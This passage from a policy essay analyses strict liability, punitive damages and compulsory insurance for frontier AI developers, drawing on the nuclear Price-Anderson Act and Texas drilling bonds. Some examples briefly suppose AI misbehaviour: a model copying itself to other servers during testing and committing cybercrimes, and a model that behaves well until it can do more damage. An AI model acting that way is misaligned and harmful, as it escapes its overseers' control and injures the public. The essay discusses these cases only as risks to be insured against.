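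Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, and more of it as their models gain dangerous capabilities. Strict liability alone does not ensure that a developer could pay an $800 billion award, and it does not help when no accident precedes the catastrophe. Under the insurance requirement, a developer could not deploy a model until it had persuaded an insurer to cover it at an affordable price, or investors to put up enough money instead. This way, the company would pay something for the risk before anyone was hurt.

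An insurer might also take the danger more seriously than the developer does. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that the companies that most underestimate the risks, even irrationally, will be the quickest to release models. The threat of a lawsuit does little to deter an executive who is sure that the model is safe, but the executive would still have to convince an insurer.

Punitive damages are hard to combine with insurance. California and New York generally do not let insurers pay them, because a wrongdoer whose insurer pays escapes the punishment. A legislature could make an exception for AI, but an $800 billion award would still be 80 times the size of the largest policies Weil mentions. He still presents all three reforms as one framework, according to Harvard College's (2026) advertisement for a talk he gave in February.

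### The malice requirement and the Constitution

Under current law, a plaintiff can usually get punitive damages only by showing that the defendant acted with malice or recklessness. California requires "clear and convincing" evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and a plaintiff suing a company must tie that conduct to someone senior. Weil thinks plaintiffs could not meet this kind of test in most AI cases. Ramakrishnan is more optimistic about the worst cases, arguing that a developer would "invite a punitive damages award" if it defended itself by saying it had no way to reduce a model's dangerous behavior, because it released the model anyway.

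This requirement comes from state law, so a state legislature can remove it, and in principle a state's highest court can too. A legislature can also lift statutory limits on the amount of punitive damages. Florida, for example, ordinarily caps them at three times the compensatory damages or $500,000, whichever is greater.

Legislatures cannot remove the limits on punitive damages that the US Supreme Court has drawn from the Constitution's guarantee of due process. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), a car insurer had refused to settle claims against a customer who caused a fatal crash, which left him facing a judgment well above his policy limit. Utah's courts awarded him and his wife $1 million in compensation and $145 million in punitive damages. The Supreme Court threw out the punitive award. It declined to set a fixed limit but said few awards of ten or more times the compensation would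 be constitutional.

In Weil's drug-trial example, the punitive damages are 200 times the compensation. If they were nine times the compensation, each participant would get $900,000 instead of $20 million, and the developer would pay $90 million in all, less than 5 percent of the $2 billion of expected harm.

An older case gives Weil some support. In *TXO Production v. Alliance Resources* (1993), the Supreme Court upheld punitive damages of $10 million although the victim of a dishonest scheme over oil and gas rights had lost only $19,000. Several justices thought it mattered that the scheme could have cost the victim millions. They quoted an example of the kind of near miss Weil describes, in which a man fires a gun into a crowd and, by luck, breaks only a $10 pair of glasses. A jury could award thousands of dollars to teach him to be careful.

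But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court limited which potential harm counts. A smoker's widow had won $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages in Oregon, after her lawyer asked the jury to think of all the other smokers in the state. Five justices held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the case, though it may consider the danger to others when judging how bad the conduct was. A court that compares an award with the potential harm may count only the potential harm to the plaintiff.

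This is probably the most serious legal obstacle to Weil's formula, because nearly all of N is harm to other people. In the extinction example, the plaintiff risked losing one life, worth $10 million, and the $800 billion award is 80,000 times that. Weil could argue that the award is a charge for creating a risk, not a punishment for injuring strangers, and that the developer can dispute the size of the risk in court. But a judge who told jurors to multiply by eight billion lives would risk having the verdict reversed on appeal. Courts do sometimes let large multiples stand. Oregon's highest court later upheld the widow's award again on state-law grounds, and the Supreme Court left it in place, though it was about 97 times the compensation.

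A legislature might do better to replace punitive damages with a civil penalty that the developer pays to the state. The rules in *State Farm* and *Philip Morris* concern awards to private plaintiffs, so they would not apply directly. The Constitution forbids excessive fines, but courts ask whether a fine is grossly disproportionate to the offense, and a legislature could define the offense as creating a catastrophic risk. Oregon already goes partway toward such a penalty by taking most of any punitive award for public purposes.

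If the state is going to collect the money anyway, it could tax the risk in advance, as Shavell suggested for a polluter, instead of waiting for an accident. Weil prefers to wait because a model's danger is harder to measure than a ton of carbon dioxide, and an accident provides evidence of it. A tax based only on a model's size would also charge careful and careless developers the same.

### Whether liability should come before regulation

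Van der Merwe and colleagues see tort law mainly as a way to fill the gap until governments regulate frontier AI, and as a supplement to regulation afterward. They think it has some advantages, because courts can judge each case on its facts instead of trying to keep rules up to date, and companies may find it harder to influence many courts than one agency.

Weil puts liability ahead of regulation. To write a good safety rule, a regulator must know how large the danger is and which precautions work. A jury applying strict liability and his punitive damages formula needs to estimate only the danger, and it does so after an accident has provided evidence. Strict liability also gives developers a reason to look for new precautions, which a list of required practices does not.

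These are good reasons to use liability for harms that follow smaller accidents. They are much weaker for extinction without a smaller accident first, because no jury would ever get the better information. A regulator could at least require tests before release, even with a poor estimate of the risk.

The two sides are closer than the title of Weil's article suggests. Weil asks legislatures to announce the liability rules in advance, because judges would take too long to set them. He also accepts direct regulation for harms that liability can't cover. For example, if Meta published a model's weights, Chinese companies might learn from them and catch up, and OpenAI might respond by releasing something less safe. No court would hold Meta liable for the resulting harm. Weil concedes that companies may also need regulation and government help to protect their models from hostile states.

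### Ramakrishnan's defense of negligence

Other scholars, including Henson in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, also favor strict liability for AI. Ramakrishnan objects that strict liability would make developers pay for all the harm their models cause, even though they collect only part of the benefit. Suppose a model teaches programming so well that one student learns to steal cryptocurrency. A developer that had to pay for every such theft might stop the model from teaching useful skills to everyone else. Under negligence law, the developer would pay only if it was unreasonable to offer the lessons at all, or to offer them without some safeguard.

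Weil answers that governments should subsidize the benefits separately. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change how a developer handles a particular kind of question, because a developer that faces liability for answering and no penalty for refusing will still program the model to refuse. This objection seems right for everyday uses. It is less persuasive for a capability such as designing new pathogens, which few customers need, though Ramakrishnan notes that courts would have trouble deciding which capabilities count as dangerous.

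Weil and Ramakrishnan also disagree about whether negligence law can apply to the decision to release a model. Weil argues that it can't when the model fails in a way that no known precaution would have prevented. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing such a model can itself be negligent, and cites *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which Pennsylvania's highest court held that a company can be negligent for selling a drug too harmful for anyone to take. If courts follow that case, negligence law constrains developers more than Shavell's model implies. The case is a better precedent for claims about releasing a model than for claims about training one that the company never releases.

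Victims may find it hard to prove that a particular lapse caused their injury, since nobody can trace a model's behavior back to a skipped test. Weil counts this as another reason for strict liability. Ramakrishnan points out that courts often accept weaker proof of causation when the defendant was clearly careless. He proposes that an obvious malfunction, such as a chatbot urging a user to commit suicide, should be enough to get a negligence claim to a jury.

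Ramakrishnan's other main argument is about harms that would bankrupt the developer. In one example, a company with $5 billion in assets chooses among safety programs that reduce the chance of a $200 billion catastrophe. The table shows the cost of each choice, including expected harm or liability, if courts treat the advanced program as reasonable care.

| Safety program | Price | Chance of catastrophe | Cost to society | Cost to the company under strict liability | Cost to the company under negligence |
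|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million | $50 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million | $200 million |

Under strict liability, the company buys the basic program. Under negligence, it buys the advanced one, because that frees it from liability. So Ramakrishnan is right that negligence can produce more care. But society would be best off with the comprehensive program, and courts can't get the company to buy it by raising the standard. If they required the comprehensive program, the company would go back to the basic one and accept the risk of bankruptcy, because that would cost it $60 million in total instead of $200 million.

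Ramakrishnan agrees that no version of tort liability is adequate for harms this large, and calls for regulation before they occur. Legislatures could also allow extra damages when a developer that has injured someone failed to investigate or disclose the harm, or failed to hire independent evaluators. Like Weil's proposal, this would use punitive damages, but juries would have a much easier question to answer, because they can find out whether a company hired evaluators but can't observe a one-in-a-million risk. The constitutional limits on the size of punitive awards could still apply, though a plaintiff would not need to ask for anything close to $800 billion.

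### Liability bills in the states

Some legislators have taken up the strict liability part of Weil's framework. Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, introduced in 2025, would have made developers strictly liable for certain injuries their models cause to non-users. It did not pass that year. Because the bill concerned injuries that had already happened, it would not have charged developers for the risk of a catastrophe that had not.

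Ramakrishnan lists several other laws and bills, most of them prompted by chatbots. California bars defendants from avoiding liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. It also lets people sue over some injuries from companion chatbots. A Florida bill proposed letting minors and their guardians sue companion chatbot companies for up to $10,000 per violation. In Congress, the AI LEAD Act would create a federal right to sue developers, modeled on product liability.

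Michigan's Senate Bill 760 comes closest to Weil's proposal in that it would allow punitive damages. But it covers minors harmed by companion chatbots, and Ramakrishnan's list describes no measure that bases damages on the risk of a larger catastrophe. State measures like these also depend on Congress not preempting them. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) opposed a proposed ten-year federal moratorium on state AI regulation, warning that it could replace new forms of accountability with a "regulatory vacuum".

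## The Price-Anderson Act: compulsory insurance for nuclear accidents

Weil wants AI developers to carry compulsory insurance against a catastrophe. Since 1957, the Price-Anderson Act has required the owners of American nuclear plants to insure the public against an accident, and it limits how much they can owe if one happens. Several proposals for AI borrow from the Act.

### Why the industry asked for a limit

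Congress made atomic energy a government monopoly in 1946. In 1954 it let private companies build and run reactors under federal licenses, but few came forward. Nobody knew whether nuclear power would make money, and a bad accident could ruin a utility or the manufacturer of a faulty part. At hearings in 1956 and 1957, utilities and manufacturers told Congress they would not take part without a limit on their liability.

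Utilities were unwilling to build nuclear plants without a limit on their liability, which Shavell's judgment-proof model does not quite predict. The model implies that a utility unable to pay for a disaster will be too willing to build. But utilities could earn a steady profit from coal, so even a small chance of losing the whole company was probably not worth taking. They may also have been bargaining. AI developers, by contrast, have gone ahead without such a limit.

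The original Act, *Pub. Law 85-256* (1957), required plant owners to buy as much liability insurance as private companies would sell, which was about $60 million per plant. The government promised up to $500 million more, and the Act capped liability at the total of $560 million.

In 1966 Congress provided for plant owners to give up most of their legal defenses after a severe release of radiation, so that victims would not have to prove negligence. In 1975 it began to replace the government's share of the compensation with money from the industry. After an accident at any plant, every owner would contribute up to $5 million per reactor. The liability limit stayed at $560 million, although inflation had cut its value roughly in half. In 1988 Congress raised the contribution to $63 million per reactor, which lifted the limit into the billions.

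### The layers today

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, describes two layers of cover in its *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. The first is $500 million of private liability insurance for each site. Only American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, sells it. In 2025 the average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million. Private cover has shrunk in real terms, because the $60 million that insurers offered in 1957 would be worth nearly $700 million now.

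The second layer consists of retrospective premiums, which owners pay only after an accident. If the damage from an accident at any plant exceeds $500 million, the owners of all the large reactors split the excess equally per reactor. eCFR's *Title 10*, the online edition of federal nuclear regulations, currently caps the premium at $158.026 million per reactor for each accident, and at $24.714 million in any one year. If the money runs short, a surcharge of up to 5 percent can be added to the maximum. The NRC counted 95 reactors in the scheme in July 2025, including one in California that shut down decades ago.

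A company's promise to pay later is worth little if the company might be insolvent by then. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation*, a 2004 study by Congress's auditors, examined plants owned by limited liability companies, whose parent companies' assets may be out of reach. The rules partly address this by requiring every owner to show each year that it could pay, for example with a bond, a letter of credit or enough cash flow. If an owner defaults, the NRC can pay on its behalf, claim the money back from the owner's property, and suspend its license.

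The two layers and the surcharge total about $16.3 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress. That is also the limit on the industry's liability. If the damage is greater, the Act commits Congress to consider further relief, but does not specify the amount or the source of the money. The neighbors can't claim on their own insurance, because every American property and liability policy excludes nuclear accidents.

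Reactors below 100 megawatts, which include some of the new small designs, are outside the second layer. Their owners need at most $74 million of insurance, and the federal government covers damage above that up to $560 million. Liability is capped at that amount, the fixed limit set in 1957.

In 2024 Congress extended the scheme by 40 years, to the end of 2065. The NRC had recommended only modest changes. Reactors already in the scheme would have stayed in it anyway, so the extension matters mainly to companies that want to build new ones.

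Investors still worry about liability. Japan has agreed to help pay for a $40 billion project to build small reactors in Tennessee and Alabama. In July 2026 its state-backed lenders were holding back because they feared having to pay for a meltdown, according to nuclear-news' *US and Japan clash over meltdown liability in $40bn nuclear power deal* (2026), which reproduces a Financial Times report. American officials had told the lenders that they would owe nothing, but had not put that promise in writing.

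### Paying for a $30 billion accident

Suppose an accident at a plant with one large reactor does $30 billion of damage to the public. With 95 reactors in the scheme, the retrospective premiums come to 95 × $158.026 million, or about $15 billion.

| Source | Amount | Share of the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance on the site | $0.50 billion | 1.7% |
| Retrospective premiums | $15.01 billion | 50.0% |
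| 5 percent surcharge | $0.75 billion | 2.5% |
| Left for Congress to decide | $13.74 billion | 45.8% |

The reactor owners would take almost seven years to pay in full, at $24.714 million per reactor a year, or about $2.3 billion a year in total. Once payouts passed 15 percent of the funds, a federal court would have to approve a plan for sharing out the money, partly to keep some for people who fall ill later.

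The owner of the damaged reactor would pay $165.9 million in premiums and surcharge, about 0.5 percent of the damage. Every other owner would pay the same amount for each of its reactors, however careful it had been.

The damage from a nuclear accident could exceed the Act's limit on liability. The Congressional Research Service cites media reports that the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, in which radiation escaped from three reactors, caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public. In the United States, the limit for a similar accident would be $47.8 billion, because reactor owners would owe retrospective premiums for each of the three reactors.

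### Duke Power: standing from warm lakes

In 1973 an environmental group, a labor union and 40 people who lived near two planned nuclear plants in North and South Carolina sued the NRC and Duke Power, the utility building the plants. They asked the court to declare the limit on liability unconstitutional. They did not ask for damages or an injunction, according to an earlier ruling in the case, *Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc. v. United States Atomic Energy Commission*. The trial judge agreed that the limit was unconstitutional, and the dispute reached the U.S. Supreme Court in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc.* (1978).

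The neighbors' real complaint was that a meltdown might ruin them and leave them without full compensation. Chief Justice Burger declined to decide whether the chance of an accident, or their present fear of one, was a sufficient injury to sue over. He instead found that they had standing because the plants would discharge hot water into two nearby lakes and release small amounts of radiation during normal operation.

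He then had to link the warming of the lakes to the limit on liability. The trial judge had found a "substantial likelihood" that Duke could not finish and run the plants without the Act. If the Court struck down the limit, the plants would probably not run and would not warm the lakes. The judge based this finding largely on what the industry had told Congress in the 1950s and again in 1975, so the companies' testimony that they needed protection helped their opponents get into court.

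In his separate opinion in *Duke Power*, Justice Potter Stewart wrote that an interest in the local water temperature should not let anyone challenge a law about accidents. He called it "sheer speculation" that an accident large enough to reach the $560 million limit would ever happen. Nine months later, part of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted, but the damage to the public was far below the limit. The title of an Environmental Law Reporter commentary, *Supreme Court Jumps Standing Hurdles to Uphold Price-Anderson Act* (1978), suggests that others shared Stewart's doubts about letting the plaintiffs sue.

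Burger found that the neighbors had standing to sue, but he ruled against them. He treated the limit as ordinary economic regulation, which is constitutional unless it is arbitrary or irrational. He conceded that any figure would be somewhat arbitrary, but an accident causing more than $560 million in damage was extremely unlikely, and Congress had promised to act if one happened. He also reasoned that the neighbors got something in return for the limit, because without the Act they might have to prove fault against a utility that soon ran out of money. The neighbors argued that courts would probably have applied strict liability to a nuclear accident anyway, so the Act's waiver of defenses gave them little.

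Burger accepted that the danger was remote enough to justify the limit, and also that it was serious enough to keep private companies out of the business. These claims are in some tension, though they can both be true if the companies feared a very small chance of ruin. But in that case the limit moved the risk from shareholders, who could have spread their money over many companies, to people who lived near a reactor.

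A plaintiff worried about AI could try the same route. Noise or exhaust from a data center's generators may harm the people who live beside it, and that harm is a present injury under the *TransUnion* test. If Congress capped AI developers' liability, and the data center would not exist without the cap, these neighbors might have standing to challenge the cap. *Duke Power* suggests that they would lose on the merits, at least if Congress had given victims a reasonable substitute for a tort suit.

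### What Three Mile Island cost the insurers

The Three Mile Island accident began on March 28, 1979. Two days later, when Pennsylvania's governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave the area, the insurers already had money available for them. Adjusters advanced living expenses to the families who left and asked them to return what they did not spend. Some families returned money, several thousand dollars in all. The insurers also reimbursed more than 600 people and families for lost wages, and later settled a class action over economic losses.

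The litigation lasted until 2003. Around 2,000 people who blamed the accident for their illnesses lost in court because they could not show that they had received enough radiation. The insurers paid about $71 million, including legal costs, roughly half of the $140 million of private cover then available. No American accident has used up the first layer, so no owner has paid a retrospective premium and the larger part of the scheme is untested.

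The plant's owner lost much more than its neighbors received. A separate group of insurers paid the owner $300 million for property damage, according to ProgramBusiness' *III Insurance for Nuclear Accidents*, and the cleanup cost about $1 billion. The NRC afterward began requiring owners to carry property insurance as well, now at least $1.06 billion per site, so that they could afford to make a damaged reactor safe.

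### Whether shared liability made owners police one another

In theory, retrospective premiums give every owner a reason to care about safety at the others' plants. If all 95 reactors are equally dangerous, an owner with one reactor can expect 94 of every 95 dollars it pays in these premiums to go toward accidents at other companies' plants. But an owner that paid to make another plant safer would keep only about a ninety-fifth of the saving in premiums, so the owners would have to act together.

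After the Three Mile Island accident, plant owners set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants, grades them and recommends improvements. They also set up Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer (one owned by its customers) that covers damage to the plants themselves. An owner must belong to the institute to buy a policy, and the institute's inspections affect the premium. Trout describes the result as an unusually effective case of an industry regulating itself.

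The timing suggests that shared liability did not lead owners to create the institute. They had been liable for one another's accidents since 1975, but they created it only after one of them had a meltdown. Trout thinks this is because they owed nothing until after an accident, whereas a mutual insurer charges its members in advance. This is plausible, but it was a weak test of shared liability, because the most an owner could owe in 1979 was $5 million per reactor, about $23 million in today's money. Today's maximum of $158 million might motivate owners more. Still, the institute was at work years before Congress raised the contribution in 1988, so a large shared liability can't explain its creation either.

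The owners' shared reputation is a better explanation. Three Mile Island turned the public and regulators against the whole industry, including companies that had done nothing wrong. Concern for this reputation could also lead owners to hide problems. When the plant's owner sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging evidence about both companies began to come out, and other owners pressed them to settle. A trial might have taught the public more about reactor safety.

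The institute also relied on the government, since the NRC could shut down a plant and it could not. In one case the institute got two top executives at a plant's owner dismissed by passing damaging information to the NRC.

American Nuclear Insurers, which provides the liability insurance, also inspects plants and adds a surcharge to the premiums of those it considers riskier. Its ratings tend to agree with the NRC's reports and the institute's safety index, which shows that it can recognize an unsafe plant but not that it makes plants safer. The financial incentive is also small, since a 20% cut in the average premium would save the owner of a single reactor about $220,000 a year, barely enough to pay two engineers.

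Insurers may have been better at estimating the danger than at reducing it. Trout cites a 1981 study that inferred from insurers' premiums that they expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 years of operation. A 1975 government report had estimated once in 20,000 years. A 1992 review of actual accidents found the insurers' figure closer to the truth. The comparison may make insurers look more accurate than they were, since premiums also cover expenses and profit, and the 1981 study came after Three Mile Island.

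### The subsidy dispute

Critics call the limit a subsidy, because the public bears the risk above it and the owners pay nothing for that protection. Dubin and Rothwell (1990) estimated the subsidy at about $22 million a year per reactor under the 1988 rules. Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) corrected their method and got about $2.3 million. The Congressional Budget Office (2008) estimated about $600,000, less than 1 percent of the cost of power from a new plant.

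The estimates vary so much because nobody knows how likely a very large accident is. In the $30 billion example, the damage above the limit is $13.74 billion. Multiplying that by the yearly chance of such an accident gives the value of the protection for one reactor:

- 1 in 1,000: $13.7 million a year
- 1 in 10,000: $1.4 million a year
- 1 in 100,000: $137,000 a year

The size of the subsidy can be a misleading guide to the Act's effect on deterrence. Suppose a utility worth $20 billion owns one reactor, with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of the $30 billion accident. The expected harm to the public is $3 million a year. Without the Act, the utility could lose its entire $20 billion, so its expected loss would be $2 million a year. Under the Act, it would be liable for $165.9 million, so its expected liability is less than $17,000 a year.

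Burger answered this objection in *Duke Power* by pointing out that the utility would probably suffer the largest damage. If losing the reactor and cleaning up the site would cost the utility in the example $5 billion, it still expects to lose about $500,000 a year from accidents, before any property insurance. So the Act removes roughly three-quarters of the utility's financial incentive to be careful, not nearly all of it. This reply works for nuclear power because an accident that harms the public usually also wrecks the utility's own expensive reactor. An AI developer, by contrast, could still have its data centers and staff after its model helped someone release a pathogen.

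Burger also answered that safety came from licensing, which the limit on liability did not change. This argument has considerable merit. The NRC decides whether a company may build a reactor, approves its design, inspects it and can order it to close, whereas the insurers' clearest achievement was paying people quickly after Three Mile Island. But federal licensing did not prevent that accident, and every commercial plant has had both a federal license and compulsory insurance since 1957, so researchers cannot separate their effects by comparing plants that had only one.

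If nuclear safety depends mostly on licensing rather than the threat of liability, the public depends heavily on the regulator staying strict. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to overhaul its rules by the end of 2026. *A 'wholesale revision' of US nuclear rules is on the table* (Martucci, 2026) describes a 339-page proposal that would reduce reporting of non-emergency events and allow more flexible control-room staffing. The commission says this will not compromise safety. It has also approved changes that reduce the resources for safety inspections by about 38 percent, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis. Inspectors may have been doing unnecessary work, but if the cuts are a mistake, the threat of liability will do little to make up for them.

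## Compulsory insurance for AI developers

An insurance mandate gives a company a reason to be careful mainly if careful companies pay lower premiums. Nuclear premiums vary little with safety, so American nuclear plants are a poor test of the idea. Proposals for AI developers depend on an insurer that bases each company's premium on the risk it poses, inspects the company, and can refuse to cover it.

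### How a premium changes a company's decision

An AI startup with $5 billion in assets might have a 1 percent chance each year of causing an accident that does $20 billion of harm. It could halve that chance by spending $60 million a year on precautions, cutting the expected harm from $200 million a year to $100 million. Society would gain, but the startup can lose only its $5 billion, so the precautions would save it just $25 million a year in expected liability.

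Suppose the law makes the startup buy $20 billion of liability insurance, and the insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay out. The last row shows what happens if the law instead makes the startup hold $20 billion of its own.

| Rule | Yearly cost without the precaution | Yearly cost with it | Saving | Worth $60 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $50 million | $25 million | $25 million | No |
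| Full cover, insurer can check the precaution | $200 million | $100 million | $100 million | Yes |
| Full cover, insurer cannot check it | $200 million | $200 million | $0 | No |
| $20 billion of its own assets | $200 million | $100 million | $100 million | Yes |

If the insurer can't check how careful the startup is, the startup has less reason to be careful than it had without insurance, because it no longer has anything at stake. Economists call this moral hazard. In *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance as Solutions to the Judgment-Proof Problem*, Steven Shavell (2005) argues that compulsory full cover works well when insurers can observe how careful a company is, and can backfire when they can't. A minimum asset requirement works without anyone observing care, but the startup would have to find another $15 billion or close. The requirement would shut out any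 company that can't raise the money, including some whose work is worth more than the harm it risks.

A deductible prevents most of the moral hazard. If the startup pays the first $5 billion and the insurer pays the next $15 billion, the precaution saves the startup at least $25 million a year, as it did without insurance, and the victims receive full compensation.

The economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric prefer asset requirements for companies in financial trouble. A company that expects to fail for lack of profit has little reason to spend on safety, since it may not last long enough to be sued. Trout answers that closing companies whose assets fall below a threshold would push more of them toward failure. A $200 million premium would also strain a struggling startup, although it could spread the cost over time.

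### Oil and gas bonds in Texas

Oil and gas drilling provides some of the best evidence that a mandate can work. A driller that goes bankrupt may leave unplugged wells that pollute groundwater, and the state has to pay to plug them. Most Texas drillers could once pay a small annual fee instead of posting a bond, but a 2001 law ended that choice. Drillers now need a bond of $2 per foot of well depth, or a flat $25,000 for up to 10 wells, $50,000 for 11 to 99, and $250,000 for 100 or more. The company that issues the bond pays the state if the driller defaults, so it has a reason to charge risky drillers more or turn them away.

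Judson Boomhower's *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019) studied the change using the state's data. Small firms' environmental performance improved substantially and their production fell, with most of the lost production moving to larger firms with better environmental records. An early version of the paper estimated that about 6 percent of producers left the market immediately, and that the smallest 80 percent of those remaining cut their oil output by about 4 percent. These results are what one would expect if bankruptcy had been acting as a hidden subsidy.

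The evidence from Texas is encouraging for compulsory insurance of small AI companies, but Texas had an easier problem. It has thousands of drillers, abandoned wells are common, and people know roughly what it costs to plug one. The mandate also tended to drive out the bad firms. In AI, the largest developers build the most capable models, so a rule that mainly excludes small companies could leave most of the danger unaddressed.

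### When insurers reduce harm

Trout's December 2025 paper sets two conditions for insurance to reduce harm. Something must be giving companies too little reason to take care, and the insurer must correct this by more than it adds in moral hazard. Trout finds the most room for improvement in large accidents that injure strangers. Customers can stop buying a product that hurts them, whereas strangers have only the law. One of Trout's examples is a model that copies itself to other servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. (Trout counts any rare accident above $100 million as catastrophic, a far lower bar than a harm that no company could pay for.)

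Trout argues that frontier AI meets the first condition in several ways. Safety research costs a lot up front, and rivals can copy the results. Developers are racing for market share, and each has too little reason to protect the industry's shared reputation. Founders of young companies also tend to be overconfident. An insurer that covers several rivals wants all of them to have fewer accidents, whichever one wins the race.

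Whether insurers meet the second condition depends on the kinds of company, risk, and insurer involved, and on how insurers compete. Car insurance is one of the successes. Insurers with about 80 percent of the American market fund a research institute that develops safety technology and rates how well cars protect people in a crash.

Insurance against hacking has a worse record. During the 2010s, many insurers discovered that their ordinary policies might cover cyberattacks they had never priced. After the 2017 NotPetya attack, which the US government blamed on Russia's military, the drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under its property insurance. The insurers refused to pay, citing the policies' exclusion for acts of war, but a New Jersey appeals court ruled for Merck in 2023. Cyber insurers have also sent hacked clients to lawyers who discourage investigators from writing down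 what went wrong, because plaintiffs might obtain the report. Partly to reduce such maneuvering, Trout favors liability without proof of fault.

In 2018, the insurance broker Marsh and Munich Re, a large German company that insures other insurers, began offering businesses a policy against epidemics, but hardly anyone bought it before Covid. This supports requiring AI developers to buy insurance, because companies tend to ignore unlikely dangers even when an insurer will cover them.

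Terrorism insurance shows what can happen when insurers withdraw. Insurers began excluding terrorism after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and in 2002 Congress made them offer cover again and promised to share the losses. The government now pays 80 percent of an insurer's losses above a deductible, up to $100 billion a year for the whole program. Trout credits the program with getting more businesses insured, but notes that the government does not charge according to risk, and cites evidence that this has created moral hazard among the insurers.

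Trout concludes that the best arrangement for AI is a single specialist insurer, ideally a mutual, that covers the few major developers for catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. Developers are unlikely to set one up voluntarily, so a legislature would have to require the cover. The mandate should leave out routine accidents. It should also bar "pure captives", insurers owned by the one company they insure, because they give the developer no outside scrutiny or outside money.

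A mutual insurer owned equally by five developers would give its members a much stronger reason to watch one another than the 95-reactor nuclear pool does. A member that paid to make a rival safer would keep about a fifth of the saving, compared with a ninety-fifth in the nuclear pool. But members would have to show their secrets to an insurer partly owned by their competitors, and they might prefer an insurer that doesn't inspect too closely.

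### Why more money is not the main benefit

Trout does not think the largest developers are especially likely to be judgment-proof, at least for any sum that insurance could cover. The biggest liability and property policies pay a few billion dollars, and a company that combines several can get no more than about $20 billion. Alphabet or Meta could pay that without insurance. Trout was less sure about OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025, but Anthropic has since become much richer. It has $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), but it has also committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing. If it went bankrupt, victims would compete with its suppliers for what remained.

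A $20 billion policy would therefore do little about the largest risks. In the earlier example, a developer with $100 billion in assets has a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of doing $10 trillion of harm. If the policy paid out on top of the developer's own assets, a fair premium would be $20 million a year. A precaution that cost $1 billion and halved the risk would save the developer only $10 million in premiums and $50 million in expected liability.

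The insurer's inspections and conditions could still matter, because the insurer can refuse to cover a developer at any premium. Trout also expects that reducing the risk of an insurable catastrophe would reduce the risk of extinction if the two risks are correlated. A correlation is plausible if the danger comes from poor containment, which could lead to either outcome, but less plausible if it comes from a model that behaves well until it can do much more damage.

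### What AI developers can buy now

Most ordinary business policies did not mention AI until recently, and courts tend to read unclear wording in the policyholder's favor. Insurers are now excluding AI explicitly. State insurance commissioners have approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies, according to an April 2026 news report cited in CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). Existing policies almost certainly exclude many of the worst cases anyway, because the standard exclusions include warlike acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, according to Trout.

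Some companies sell specialist policies. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. Armilla, a Canadian company, and Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, cover businesses that build or use AI tools. Their advertised limits are in the tens of millions of dollars. Reaching $20 billion would take 400 policies of $50 million each.

Frontier developers have had trouble buying enough insurance. EconoFact, an economics website, says the Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI could not get as much cover as its lawsuits might require. The newspaper put OpenAI's cover for new AI risks at up to $300 million. EconoFact adds that insurers lack reliable data on AI losses, and that some developers have considered setting aside investors' money instead. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports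 that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover its $1.5 billion settlement with authors whose books it had copied. It also reports that Anthropic has given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other parties' losses without limit. Customers whose own insurers exclude AI are likely to demand more of these.

Anthropic made these disclosures in its registration statement, the document an American company files before it sells shares to the public. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that Anthropic had already warned in the October 26 version that one insurer, or even the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a catastrophe. *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026) reports that the company also conceded that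 its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage". Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other nonprofits suing in San Francisco cite page 53 of the November 10 amendment for the warning about the whole industry. A week later, in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic proposed to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise roughly $59 billion before fees.

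Such warnings are weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. Companies list every danger they can think of because investors find it harder to sue over a risk that the company disclosed. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, describes more than 90 pages of these disclosures. But Anthropic is right about the scale of the possible losses. By Trout's figures, American property and liability insurers hold about $1.1 trillion beyond what they expect to pay out, and that money also backs the country's home, car and business policies. A $10 trillion catastrophe would cost about nine times as much.

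Insurance is in short supply, but frontier developers have gone ahead without full cover. CSIS, a Washington think tank, argues that for many American businesses an activity they can't insure is effectively prohibited, which may be true of a hospital or a bank deciding whether to use an AI system. If a state required developers to have $20 billion of cover and nobody would sell it, though, frontier development there would stop because of underwriters' decisions, whereas the nonprofits want a judge to stop it.

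California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two state laws on frontier AI, do not require developers to carry insurance. California does require companies that test driverless cars on public roads to have $5 million in insurance, a bond, or proof that they can cover themselves.

### Who would carry the risk

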